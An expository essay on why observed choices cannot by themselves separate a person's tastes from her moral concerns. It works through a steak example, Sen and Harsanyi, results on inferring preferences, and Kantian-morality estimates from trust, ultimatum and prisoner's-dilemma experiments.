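# Telling likes from moral concerns in a person's choices

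## Why the same choices fit many mixtures of liking and morality

Preference inference means working out what people value from their choices. Most methods give each option a single number, its total utility, which combines everything that attracts a person to the option or puts them off it. That total doesn't separate the person's reasons. A woman who orders lentils instead of steak may dislike meat, or she may like it well enough but object to killing animals, and her order is the same in both cases.

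Suppose that she eats often at a restaurant with only these two dishes, at the same price, and that she orders steak 12% of the time. An economist who wants to put a number on this begins with the idea of revealed preference: if she takes one thing when she could have had another, she has shown that she prefers it. Utility is a numerical record of such preferences, with higher numbers for preferred options. Because she does not order the same dish every night, the economist also needs a choice model, meaning a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. The usual one is the logit rule, under which the chance of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility:

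P(steak) = exp(U(steak)) / [exp(U(steak)) + exp(U(lentils))]

Only the difference between the two utilities affects the result, so we can set the utility of lentils to 0. The odds of steak are then exp(U(steak)). Her actual odds are 12 to 88, or about 0.136, and the natural logarithm of 0.136 is about −2. A total utility of about −2 for steak therefore best predicts her orders at this restaurant.

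In machine learning, the same rule is called Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes an additional number, β, which multiplies utility and expresses how reliably a person picks what she values most. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best option. The calculation above sets β to 1. Under the rule, the odds between two dishes stay the same whatever else is on the menu. This simplifies the arithmetic, though real diners may well break the pattern when two dishes are close substitutes.

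### Two accounts of a refusal

The −2 is the sum of her liking for steak and her moral concern about eating it. Liking is how much she enjoys or wants steak, apart from whether she thinks eating it is right. Moral concern is how much her judgement that eating it is right or wrong affects her choice. If she dislikes meat but has no moral objection to eating it, liking is −2 and moral concern is 0. If she enjoys meat but objects to the killing, liking might be +1 and moral concern −3. Both pairs add up to −2, so she orders steak 12% of the time in either case.

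Then the restaurant replaces the steak with cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without killing an animal. Assume that it tastes the same to her and costs the same, and that she has no moral objection to it. The woman who dislikes meat still faces an option worth −2 and picks it 12% of the time. For the woman who objected to the killing, the −3 has gone and the +1 remains, so she picks it 73% of the time. Other splits of the same −2 give other forecasts:

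| Liking for steak | Moral concern about steak | Orders steak now | Would order cultured meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +2 | 12% | 2% |
| −2 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| +1 | −3 | 12% | 73% |
| +3 | −5 | 12% | 95% |

The top row describes an unusual but possible case: someone who strongly dislikes steak but feels she ought to eat it, perhaps because her family raises cattle. An observer can't use her past orders to favor one row over another, yet the rows' forecasts of how often she will choose the new dish range from almost never to almost always.

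Some changes to the menu affect her choices the same way on every row. A better marinade that raises her liking by 1 takes the total from −2 to −1, and her orders of steak rise to 27% whichever row is true of her. Her choices differ between rows when something removes or scales one of the two parts. Suppose a book persuades her that killing animals is twice as bad as she had thought. If she has the moral objection, her moral concern goes from −3 to −6, her total falls to −5, and she orders steak less than 1% of the time. If she avoids steak only because she dislikes meat, her moral concern is 0, so doubling it changes nothing and she still orders steak 12% of the time.

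The split also affects what counts as treating her well. Suppose a friend cooks for her and passes off real steak as cultured meat. If she dislikes meat, the friend has served her a bad dinner. If she likes meat but objects to killing, she has enjoyed her dinner and has a serious complaint against the friend. The figure of −2 doesn't show which of these has happened. It also doesn't show whether lentils are what she would rather eat or whether she gives up a pleasure every time she orders them.

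### The general result

None of this depends on steak or on the particular numbers. Write L(x) for how much a person likes option x, M(x) for her moral concern about it, and U(x) = L(x) + M(x) for the total. Now take any function f at all that assigns a number to each option, and define a new pair:

L′(x) = L(x) + f(x)
M′(x) = M(x) − f(x)

The sum L′(x) + M′(x) is still U(x), because f cancels. If her choices depend on the options only through U, the new pair implies the same choices as the old one from every menu. Setting f(steak) = 3 and f(lentils) = 0 turns the woman who dislikes meat into the woman who objects to killing. The argument doesn't require the logit rule. It holds for any rule that depends only on totals, such as always taking the option with the highest total.

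Economists call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the data and the stated assumptions. Here the totals are identifiable, up to a constant added to all of them, but the split between liking and morality is not. More data of the same kind do not help. After a thousand dinners, an observer could estimate the total for steak with a standard error of about 0.1, but would know no more about the split than after the first. Adding dishes to the menu does not help either, because each dish adds one total and two unknowns.

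Most methods assume that liking and moral concern add up to a single total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, among others, dispute that such a total can represent what people value, but the difficulty of telling the two parts apart is easiest to see when they are added.

To separate the two parts, an observer has to rule out most choices of f, which requires an assumption about one of the parts. The cultured-meat example used two assumptions. The first was that she likes cultured meat exactly as much as steak. If every admissible split must satisfy that assumption, f has to take the same value for both. The second was that she has no more moral concern about cultured meat than about lentils, which forces f to be equal for those two as well. So f is the same for all three dishes, and moving a constant from one part to the other changes no comparison between dishes. The gap in moral concern between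 steak and lentils is now identifiable, because it equals the total for steak minus the total for cultured meat. If she orders cultured meat 73% of the time, its total is +1. Steak's total is −2, so the gap is −3.

The accuracy of the answer depends on the two assumptions. Suppose cultured meat is a little mushy and she likes it 1 less than steak. Her true liking for steak is still +1 and her true moral concern is still −3, but cultured meat now has a total of 0, so she orders it half the time. An observer who still assumes equal taste will estimate her moral concern at −2 instead of −3, because he ignores the difference in texture. His estimates fit her orders perfectly, so he can't detect the mistake from them.

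### Separation and labelling

If the assumptions hold and the observer gets his −3, he has achieved separation, meaning he has found that two components lie behind her choices and has estimated each. He still needs separate grounds for labelling, which means deciding which component is a like and which is a moral concern. The cultured-meat choice isolates how an animal's death affects her orders. That effect could come from conscience, but it could just as well come from disgust at the thought of a carcass. Removing the killing may also remove the disgust, so the same rise from 12% to 73% could occur without any moral judgement.

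Some evidence suggests that a person's disgust at meat can depend on the killing itself. In *Representations of Death Among Italian Vegetarians*, an ethnographic study of reasons for avoiding meat, a prevalent theme was the animal's death as the basis of disgust, which was closely tied to ideas about health. For a person like that, removing the killing also removes the disgust, so an experiment that only removes the killing can't separate moral concern from dislike.

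Asking people for their reasons does not always help either. *I Feel Sorry for Them*, a study of how Australian meat consumers see the transport of sheep and cattle, reports that participants often called the transport "disgusting". They may have judged it wrong because the crowding and dirt repelled them, or they may have judged it cruel and used "disgusting" to condemn it. The researchers found it difficult to separate disgust from moral judgment in the participants' answers, or to tell which caused which.

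Psychologists who classify why people reject food run into the same overlap. According to *Food Neophobia and Food Disgust*, Paul Rozin and his co-workers distinguished four reasons: distaste for how a thing tastes or smells, fear of harm, a sense that the thing is not fit to eat on cultural or ideological grounds, and disgust at what it is or where it came from. A later version of the theory extended disgust to moral violations. Distaste clearly belongs with liking, while moral disgust looks more like moral concern. Ordinary disgust at meat could belong with either, depending on what set it off.

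It may also move from one side to the other over a lifetime. A person might stop eating meat on principle and only later come to find it disgusting, or the disgust might come first. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* points out that most studies of the question looked at vegetarians whom meat already disgusted, which makes it hard to say which came first. If principle can turn into disgust, then the woman with a liking of +1 and a moral concern of −3 could, ten years later, have a liking of −2 and hardly think about the animals any more, having ordered steak 12% of the time throughout.

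A person's choices may also depend on more than liking and moral concern. *Motivations matter*, a paper on the psychological health of vegetarians, separates those who gave up meat for animals or the environment from those who did so for their own health. It suggests that the health-minded may weigh the diet's benefits and drawbacks, while the others may regard it as worthwhile in itself. A method that includes only liking and moral concern must count worry about cholesterol as one or the other, usually liking, since liking tends to be whatever remains after the moral part is removed.

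A wider range of choices can make one label more plausible than another. If the woman also refuses to buy steak for a guest who loves it, or votes to close the local slaughterhouse, disgust at eating meat herself becomes a poor explanation. But this inference depends on a view of conscience that did not come from her choices, for instance that conscience extends to what other people eat.

### Sen's question and Harsanyi's two kinds of preference

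Amartya Sen's lecture *Rational Fools* (1977) is the best-known statement of the complaint that economists use one ranking to represent too many things. Sen starts from the definitions of revealed preference, under which a person whose choices are consistent will appear to be maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. This follows from how economists have defined the words, not from any discovery about people. Sen adds that this way of arguing is old, and that Joseph Butler was already attacking it from the pulpit in the 1720s.

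He does not claim that the theory is empty, since inconsistent choices could refute it. For example, someone might pick x over y and then promptly pick y over x. But this is hard to test in practice, because people like variety and their tastes change, so a reversal proves little. The woman in the restaurant reverses her choice roughly one night in eight. The logit rule treats these reversals as noise, but she may simply want a change.

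Sen's main objection is that the theory has too little structure. Economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks ought to be done and describe what she actually does. Sen writes that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Describing the woman who likes steak and objects to killing takes at least two orderings, because she would enjoy steak most but thinks it right to eat lentils. An observer of her choices sees only the ordering that describes her behaviour, which also puts lentils first.

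Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment, a difference that a single preference ordering hides. You feel sympathy if knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Acting from sympathy is in one sense acting for yourself, because you feel better when the other person does. Commitment can lead you to choose something you expect to leave you worse off than another available option, so it breaks the link between choice and welfare that much of economic theory depends on.

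Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment complicates the division of the steak into +1 and −3. If thoughts of the slaughterhouse would spoil the woman's dinner, then lentils are the more pleasant meal for her, and the −3 is sympathy, which belongs with her likes. If she would fully enjoy the steak but still refuses it, the −3 is commitment. In both cases she orders the same meals and responds the same way to cultured meat. Sen's distinction is probably the most exact account of what it would mean to call the −3 moral, but choices from a menu can't test whether the −3 is moral in that sense.

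Sen himself argued that observing a person's choices reveals at most the ranking that describes her behaviour, and that evidence about commitment must also come from other sources, including introspection and discussion. He proposed that a person's morality is better described by a ranking of rankings. She can place the ranking that follows her interests above or below the one that ignores her sympathies, and both below the one she thinks most moral. A ranking of rankings can also express a wish about one's own preferences, as in Sen's example of a person who wishes he liked vegetarian food more. Sen conceded that commitment would seldom matter in private purchases of most consumer goods, apart from unusual acts such as a boycott of South African avocados. He expected it to matter much more in work, in voting and in paying for public goods. Refusing to buy meat on principle is perhaps the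 closest that ordinary shopping comes to the kind of commitment he described.

More than twenty years earlier, the economist John Harsanyi had distinguished two kinds of preference within one person in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). A person's "subjective" preferences are those she actually has, and her "ethical" preferences are those she has when she considers matters impersonally. To find her ethical preferences, she should ask which state of society she would choose if she had an equal chance of being put in the place of anyone in it, with that person's tastes as well as income. In Harsanyi's example, a man who gains from an unequal distribution of income may morally disapprove of it but still prefer it to a more equal one, and even fight for it. Harsanyi calls such conduct morally regrettable "but certainly not logically inconceivable".

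Harsanyi's subjective preferences include whatever moral considerations move a person, so they are closer to total utility than to liking. The economist Kenneth Arrow had distinguished a person's tastes, which concern only her own consumption, from her values, which also take in ethical considerations, and Harsanyi counts Arrow's values as subjective preferences. Harsanyi's ethical preferences are not part of that total and may have no effect on conduct, as with the man who fights for the inequality he condemns. A moral concern in the sense used for the steak lies between the two, because it is a moral judgement but counts only so far as it changes what a person orders. Sen found Harsanyi's pair too coarse for a related reason. Someone may act against her own welfare out of loyalty to a neighbourhood or a class. Such loyalty is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everyone, and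 it is unclear which of Harsanyi's two categories it belongs to.

### Errors of reasoning

Calculating a total utility of −2 from her orders assumes that she tends to choose what she values more. Without that assumption, her orders don't determine the total, let alone how it divides between liking and morality. Under the logit rule, a utility of −2 with β = 1 gives a 12% chance of ordering steak, and so does a utility of +2 with β = −1, which describes a woman who loves steak and systematically acts against her own preferences.

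Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which measures how good each action is for her in each situation, and a planner p, which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more observations of it would not help. This ambiguity creates a risk for a system that acts on her behalf. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as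 bad as the worst one it could have followed.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's choices, as scientists commonly do with other data, does not reveal what she values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose a diner always orders lentils. One explanation is that she wants nothing and orders them by fixed habit. Another is that she is perfectly rational and values doing whatever she in fact does. A third is that she is perfectly irrational and has the opposite values. A short program can build each of these absurd explanations from a description of her behaviour. Any explanation that fits, sensible or not, must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the absurd ones. Reversing the sign of the sensible explanation's reward function,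 and having the planner reverse it back, gives a nearly as simple explanation in which she has exactly the opposite preferences.

They also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, but they have not proved this and present it as a conjecture. A sensible account would have to state how strong each human bias is in different circumstances. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would need a great many facts like these. It would also have to take a position on what counts as an error, and people disagree about that between cultures, within them, and sometimes with their own earlier opinions. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, since one could contrive a language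 in which the sensible account is the shortest program of all. It holds for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, as ordinary ones can.

The two difficulties compound each other. Changing f shifts value between liking and moral concern but leaves their total the same. If the planner is unknown, the total itself can take any value. Even an observer who knew that the woman's liking for steak was +1 could treat her choosing lentils 88% of the time as a bias, an irrational aversion that keeps her from getting what she wants, where another would see a moral concern of −3. Both readings fit her orders. Simplicity doesn't identify the split any better than it identifies the planner. The simplest division of any total counts all of it as liking and sets moral concern to zero for every option, so choosing by simplicity would rule out moral concern by default.

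People still judge one another's motives and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, which they cannot have learned from observing behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

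## Separating moral concern from fairness and selfishness in two-player games

Economists who study motives in the laboratory usually work with money instead of food, so that they know what each choice is worth to everyone it affects. They still have to separate the motives behind a choice. Someone who gives a stranger half of ten euros may care about the stranger, may dislike having more than the stranger does, or may think that anyone in her position ought to share. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) tried to measure how much motives like these contribute to people's choices. They assumed an exact formula for utility in which only moral concern depends on what a person would earn if the other player behaved exactly as she does.

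The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on a principle one could will everyone to follow. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned it into a utility function that combines self-interest with a concern for what would happen if others acted the same way. They called a person with these preferences *Homo moralis*. They had found, using mathematical models of evolution, that natural selection favours such people.

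### The games and the formula

In the experiment, at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 136 people each faced 18 games, six of each of three kinds. One player moved first and the other responded. The prizes were four amounts of points, T > R > P > S, which changed from game to game. Each point was worth 17 euro cents.

In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first mover cooperates or defects, and the second mover sees this before choosing between the same two actions. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other player gets S. In the trust game, the first mover can decline to invest, which gives both players P. If she invests, the second mover either gives back, so both get R, or keeps the money, so he gets T and she gets S. In the ultimatum game, the first mover proposes either an equal split, with R for each player,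 or an unequal one, with T for herself and P for the second mover. The second mover can refuse the unequal split, which leaves both players with S.

Subjects were equally likely to get either role and didn't know which they would have, so they said what they would do at every decision point in both. They also guessed what percentage of the other people in the room would make each choice. Van Leeuwen and Alger paid them for their choices in one randomly drawn game and for the accuracy of their guesses in another, so that nobody could use a guess to insure against a bad outcome. An ordinary record of choices lacks both the guesses and the decisions players would have made in situations that never arose, and both are needed to separate moral concern from fairness and selfishness.

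A subject's utility from a strategy, meaning a complete plan for both roles, is:

(1 − κ) × (the payoff she expects)
− α × (the amount by which she expects to be behind)
− β × (the amount by which she expects to be ahead)
+ κ × (the payoff she would expect if the other player used her strategy)

The middle two terms come from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model of fairness. A positive α means she dislikes having less than the other player, and a positive β means she dislikes having more. If both are positive, she is averse to inequity. If β is negative, she enjoys being ahead. κ is the weight on the Kantian term. At 0 she ignores what would happen if others acted like her, and at 1, if α and β are 0, she considers only that. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) gives an equivalent reading, in which she evaluates a strategy as if each other person would switch to it with probability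 κ. If α, β and κ are all 0, she cares only about her own money.

### Why dictator games cannot separate the motives

Many experiments on generosity use the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The game is simple, and the experimenter needn't ask about beliefs. But Van Leeuwen and Alger show that it can't distinguish altruism from Kantian concern.

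Suppose the experimenter multiplies every euro given by m. An altruist who puts weight β on the other player's payoff and 1 − β on her own (α = −β in the formula) will give everything if β/(1 − β) is greater than 1/m, and otherwise nothing. For a player with only self-interest and a Kantian concern, giving a euro costs a euro, but if the other player followed the same plan, she would receive m euros when the roles were reversed. She gives everything if κ is greater than 1/m. So an altruist with a β of 0.2 and a Kantian with a κ of 0.25 both give everything when m is above 4 and nothing when it is below 4. Varying m does not distinguish these two players, so the steak problem arises here too.

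### A payoff she never expects to receive

A trust game can separate moral concern from fairness and selfishness. In one version, both players get 30 if the first mover doesn't invest. If she invests and the second mover keeps the money, she gets 10 and he gets 90. If he gives back, both get R. Suppose a subject is certain that her opponent would invest as first mover and keep the money as second mover.

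If she cares only about money and inequality, R doesn't affect whether she invests, because she doesn't expect to receive it. Investing would turn a sure 30 into a sure 10. But if she has a Kantian concern and would herself give back, R matters, because investing would earn her R against a copy of herself. A payoff on a branch that she never expects the game to reach can therefore change whether she invests.

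For example, let α be 0, β be 0.4, κ be 0.25 and R be 50. Since the two roles are equally likely, we can add her payoffs from both and drop the common factor of one half. Suppose she plans to invest and to give back. She expects 10 as first mover and 50 as second mover, and the total of 60 is multiplied by 0.75 to give 45. Against a copy of herself she would get 50 in each role, and the total of 100 is multiplied by 0.25 to give 25. Her utility is 70. If she plans not to invest but still to give back, she expects 30 plus 50, which gives 60 after weighting. Against a copy she would get 30 in each role, which gives 15, so her utility is 75. Plans that involve keeping the money also lose 32, because she would be 80 points ahead and β is 0.4.

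| Plan | κ = 0.25, R = 50 | κ = 0.25, R = 70 | κ = 0, R = 50 | κ = 0, R = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, give back | 70 | **95** | 60 | 80 |
| Invest, keep | 68 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Don't invest, give back | **75** | 90 | 80 | **100** |
| Don't invest, keep | 73 | 73 | **88** | 88 |

With a κ of 0.25, she declines to invest when R is 50 and invests when it is 70, switching at 60. With a κ of 0, she never invests, since investing always leaves her 20 points worse off. Only her first move reveals the Kantian concern, because her decision as second mover changes with R even when κ is 0. She keeps the money when R is 50 and gives back when it is 70, since giving back then means giving up fewer points.

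To separate moral concern from fairness and selfishness, we assume that money and inequality matter to her only in outcomes she expects, while moral concern also covers an outcome she doesn't expect. Like the assumption that cultured meat tastes exactly like steak, this rules out most ways of moving value from one motive to another.

The example uses a fairly strong moral concern. In this game κ must exceed 0.2 before she will invest at an R of 70, and most of the subjects had a lower κ. A weaker κ makes investing less unattractive but not her best choice, so it affects only how often she departs from her best choice. For example, if κ is 0.10, α is 0 and the noise is at the median that van Leeuwen and Alger estimated, the logit rule predicts that a subject who plans to give back will invest about 17% of the time when R is 50 and 25% when it is 70. With a κ of 0, she would invest 10% of the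 time in both cases. Differences this small are hard to detect in one person who plays each game once.

### What van Leeuwen and Alger found

In the three trust games with these payoffs, 18% of the subjects invested when R was 50, 35% when it was 60 and 46% when it was 70. That rise alone proves little, because the subjects also expected more of the others to give back. Their average guess was 19% when R was 50 and 31% when it was 70. A player with those average beliefs who wanted only money would expect to lose 12.4 points by investing when R was 50 but only 1.4 when it was 70, so she too would find investing more tempting.

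Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore fitted the formula to each subject's choices using her own stated beliefs, with a logit rule over complete strategies. In their core sample of 112 people, the median α was 0.11, the median β 0.18 and the median κ 0.10. The typical subject thus gave about 10% of the weight to the payoff she would get against a copy of herself and 90% to the payoff she expected. Estimates of κ ranged from −0.16 to 0.72.

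The other 24 subjects, nearly 18% of the total, each had at least one estimate above 2 or below −2. Some estimates were absurd, such as a κ of 39,590 for one person, and the formula gives no usable account of this group's choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest that these people either followed a rule that the formula doesn't cover or chose too erratically for any utility function to fit. Their preregistered plan contained no rule for excluding subjects, but the exclusion does not seem to drive the result. With all 136 subjects included, the medians are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.11.

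Van Leeuwen and Alger also looked for types, groups of people whom a single set of values describes well. With two types, about 62% of the core sample dislike both being behind (α = 0.12) and being ahead (β = 0.35), while the other 38% dislike only being behind (α = 0.18, β = 0). Both types have a κ of 0.10. With three types, κ ranges from 0.09 to 0.15. No purely selfish type appeared, but when they analysed each of the 112 subjects separately and penalised extra parameters, pure self-interest best described 21 of them. The evidence for moral concern is much firmer for the group than for most individuals, since by the same standard κ was worth including for only 21 subjects, compared with 77 for β.

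How much κ adds depends on the test. Van Leeuwen and Alger scored each model on how well it fitted the choices, with penalties for extra parameters and for unclear sorting of people into types. Lower scores are better. Adding κ to the two-type model with α and β lowered the score from 4,624 to 4,557. Adding reciprocity (treating the other player differently depending on whether he has been kind or unkind) instead lowered it to 4,542, and adding both lowered it to 4,482. Kantian concern and reciprocity evidently account for different parts of the behaviour.

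As a harder test, they estimated each subject's values from 17 games and used them to predict her strategy in the eighteenth. Guessing would be right 20.8% of the time. Self-interest predicted 48.8% of strategies correctly, α and β together 55.2%, and α, β and κ 55.5%. A model with α, β and reciprocity reached 59.1%, and adding κ to it lowered accuracy to 58.8%. When they allowed for each subject's dislike of risk, adding κ helped more, raising accuracy from 55.1% to 57.2%. κ is therefore of modest use for forecasting choices in games like these.

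### Changing the assumptions

Van Leeuwen and Alger report several versions of the analysis. The estimates below treat the whole core sample as one person, except in the second row:

| Version | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| All 136 subjects | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Reciprocity included | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| κ left out | 0.06 | 0.32 | – |
| Logarithmic utility of money | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
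| Actual play used in place of stated beliefs | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

κ is positive wherever they include it, which is the best evidence in its favour. Its size is much less secure, and β is less secure still. Leaving κ out cuts the estimated dislike of being behind by more than half. One likely reason is that the two motives pull against each other when a player receives a low offer. Dislike of being behind makes her want to refuse it, while universal refusal would leave everyone poorer, so a higher κ can offset a higher α.

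The main analysis assumes that a subject is indifferent to risk, so that 80 points are worth twice as much to her as 40. But 83% of subjects chose cautiously in a separate lottery task. When van Leeuwen and Alger instead assumed logarithmic utility, under which each extra point is worth less than the one before, the model fitted better, κ doubled and the dislike of being ahead disappeared.

This can happen in the ultimatum games. An unequal offer of 85 and 15 and an equal split of 50 and 50 both average 50 over the two roles, so a risk-neutral Kantian has no reason to prefer the equal one. Logarithmic utility gives her a reason, since the equal split protects her from ending up with 15. An equal offer attributed to β in the first analysis can therefore be attributed to κ in the second. The subjects' offers are the same in both analyses, so how much of their behaviour counts as moral depends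 on the assumption about risk.

Beliefs matter as much. Suppose a woman has a κ of 0, an α of 0 and a β of 0.55, and thinks there is a 40% chance that her opponent will give back. She expects 26 points from investing when R is 50 and 34 when it is 70, compared with a sure 30 if she doesn't invest, so she invests only when R is 70. Her β is large enough to make her give back in both cases. The woman with a κ of 0.25 makes the same four choices, so an observer can tell them apart only by their beliefs. If the woman with a κ of 0 reports that she expects her opponent to keep the money, the observer will credit her with a moral concern that she doesn't have.

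Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, point out that κ can also be read as a false consensus effect, in which a person assumes that others are like her and will choose as she does, or as magical thinking, in which she feels that her own choice makes others more likely to choose the same. Van Leeuwen and Alger reply to such readings that biased beliefs would show up in the part of the formula that uses her beliefs. That is a good answer to false consensus, provided that she reports her beliefs accurately. It is weaker against magical thinking, because the experiment records only one guess for each decision point, not what she would have expected from others had she chosen differently.

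When van Leeuwen and Alger replaced stated beliefs with the subjects' actual choices, the fit worsened and κ rose to 0.27. The correlation between individuals' κ in this version and in the main one was only 0.22. A researcher could therefore trust the finding that people on average have some Kantian concern but still hesitate to rank two subjects by their κ.

Before the experiment, van Leeuwen and Alger checked their method on simulated players whose parameter values they knew. At the noise level of a typical subject, most estimates were close to the true values. This shows that the games can identify α, β and κ for people who follow the formula, but not that real people follow it.

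The method can produce a positive κ even when the chooser probably isn't asking what would happen if everybody did the same. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) gave the same 18 games to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and fitted the same formula. The model cooperated almost every time as first mover in the prisoner's dilemmas and barely responded to changes in the payoffs. Its κ was still 0.05, about half the human value and significantly different from zero. Lu and colleagues doubt that this reflects Kantian reasoning, and suggest that a fixed rule of cooperating where possible would explain it. They describe their estimates as a summary of behaviour within an assumed structure. A positive κ in human subjects is better supported, because people's choices did respond to the payoffs, but statistical significance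 alone can't establish that anyone reasoned in a Kantian way.

New data on people have so far supported the original finding. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?* (2024), Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether uncertainty about one's role affects behaviour. According to Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, drawing subjects' attention to that uncertainty made them act more generously, and the estimated κ was again positive and significant. Alger worked on both experiments, so this is not a fully independent replication. The effect of drawing attention to roles also raises doubt about how far the result extends. Van Leeuwen and Alger had to leave roles uncertain, because a player can't compare herself with a copy unless both could be in the same position. A landlord negotiating with a tenant knows his role, and he may give less thought to what he would do as the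 tenant.

### What κ counts as moral

If the formula is right and the beliefs are accurate, the experiment separates κ from α and β. Van Leeuwen and Alger call κ a moral concern and α and β social preferences, but those names fit some of the choices in their games badly.

In the trust game with an R of 50, a second mover whom the first mover has trusted can either split the money, so that both have 50, or keep 90 and leave 10. The Kantian term is the same for both choices, because a player who invests and whose copies do the same collects 100 over the two roles either way. Many people, however, would call keeping 90 a betrayal. The term also does not penalise an offer of 85 and 15, provided that the player would accept such an offer herself. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, where a lone defector and his victim together earn more than two cooperators do, a κ of 0.2 with no other social motive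 leads a player to defect first but to cooperate after the other player has defected. In all these cases, the term rewards a high average payoff over both roles. It is therefore closer to Harsanyi's ethical preferences, in which a person imagines an equal chance of being anyone, than to everyday ideas of keeping faith or sharing fairly.

The two types also show a gap between what is called moral and how people behave. The 38% who dislike only being behind chose to defect at every point in 84% of their prisoner's dilemmas, and in 83% of their trust games they neither invested nor gave back. Among the other 62%, the most common plan in the trust games was to invest and give back. Both groups have a κ of 0.10, but the cooperative group differs in its β, which van Leeuwen and Alger do not count as moral.

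How we label the refusal of a low offer also depends on the model. A responder who turns down 15 points so that a greedy proposer gets less might say she is defending fairness. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe prove that in a model with α and κ, where β is 0, a player refuses a positive offer only if α is positive, and they conclude that spite drives refusals. A player with a positive κ and an α of 0 accepts every offer. They also find that κ amplifies spite. Among players who are not too spiteful, those with a higher κ hold out for larger offers.

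This amplification comes partly from the way the formula is written. Raising κ lowers the weight on the payoff a player actually expects, so α counts for relatively more. Suppose two players are dividing 10 euros, money has constant value and the responder has an α of 0.5. If κ is 0, she refuses anything below 2.50, and if κ is 0.25, she refuses anything below about 2.86, as long as she would offer at least that much herself. If the Kantian term were added while the weight on her own payoff stayed at 1, her minimum would still be 2.50. Other studies find that people who score higher on measures of morality refuse more offers. This fits the prediction, but it would also fit the simpler view that some refusals are moral protests. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe acknowledge that morality cannot be reduced to asking what would happen if everyone did the same.

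Even the labels for the social motives have changed. In a July 2021 draft, van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) described one of their two types as combining Kantian morality with spite. In the published article, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) kept the Kantian part but described the types as combining it with dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, or both.

β is perhaps the hardest of the three to label. Someone who gives back 70 points when she could have kept 90 may feel uncomfortable at being ahead, which in Sen's terms is closer to sympathy. Or she may feel no discomfort and simply think that equal shares are right, which is closer to commitment. The formula gives both of them a high β. Van Leeuwen and Alger have made their data public, so other researchers can fit different formulas to the same choices, but no formula that uses only these choices and beliefs can tell the two apart. That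 would take a further kind of observation, such as a separate measure of which actions people consider appropriate.

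## Choices that go in circles and reveal two preferences

Van Leeuwen and Alger needed money payoffs, stated beliefs and an exact formula to pull motives apart. Sometimes a bare list of choices is enough to show that a person has two preferences, because no total utility fits the list. The economists Cunningham and de Quidt (2022), in *Implicit Preferences*, give the example of a hiring manager who compares two applicants at a time. Each applicant is a man or a woman and has either an MBA or a PhD. If both have the same degree, the manager always picks the woman. If their degrees differ, he always picks the man. So he makes four choices:

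1. the woman with an MBA over the man with an MBA
2. the man with an MBA over the woman with a PhD
3. the woman with a PhD over the man with a PhD
4. the man with a PhD over the woman with an MBA

If each applicant had a total utility, the woman with the MBA would have a higher utility than the man with the MBA, he would have a higher utility than the woman with the PhD, and so on down the list until the woman with the MBA had a higher utility than herself, which is impossible. Cunningham and de Quidt call the pattern a "figure 8", after the shape the arrows make when one draws the four applicants at the corners of a square.

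A single reversed choice proves little, as Sen warned, but random variation around a single utility can't reliably produce this circle. Under the logit rule, the logarithm of the odds of picking one applicant over another equals the difference between their utilities. Around a circle these differences add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. A manager with a single utility might make all four choices once by chance, but he can't make each of them more than half the time.

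The orders in the steak example depend only on totals, but the manager's choices also depend on what else differs between the two applicants. This extra dependence lets an observer find a second preference.

### Why mixing attributes matters

Cunningham and de Quidt let the utility of an option depend on the option next to it. The utility of x when the alternative is z is:

u(x, z) = v(x) + Σᵢ xᵢ κᵢ θᵢ(x, z)

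The first term, v(x), is the explicit value of x, which stays the same whatever the alternative. The sum is the implicit value, with one term for each attribute i. In the term for gender, xᵢ is +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. κᵢ is the direction of the manager's implicit preference, with +1 for men, −1 for women and 0 for no preference. θᵢ is how much that preference influences this comparison.

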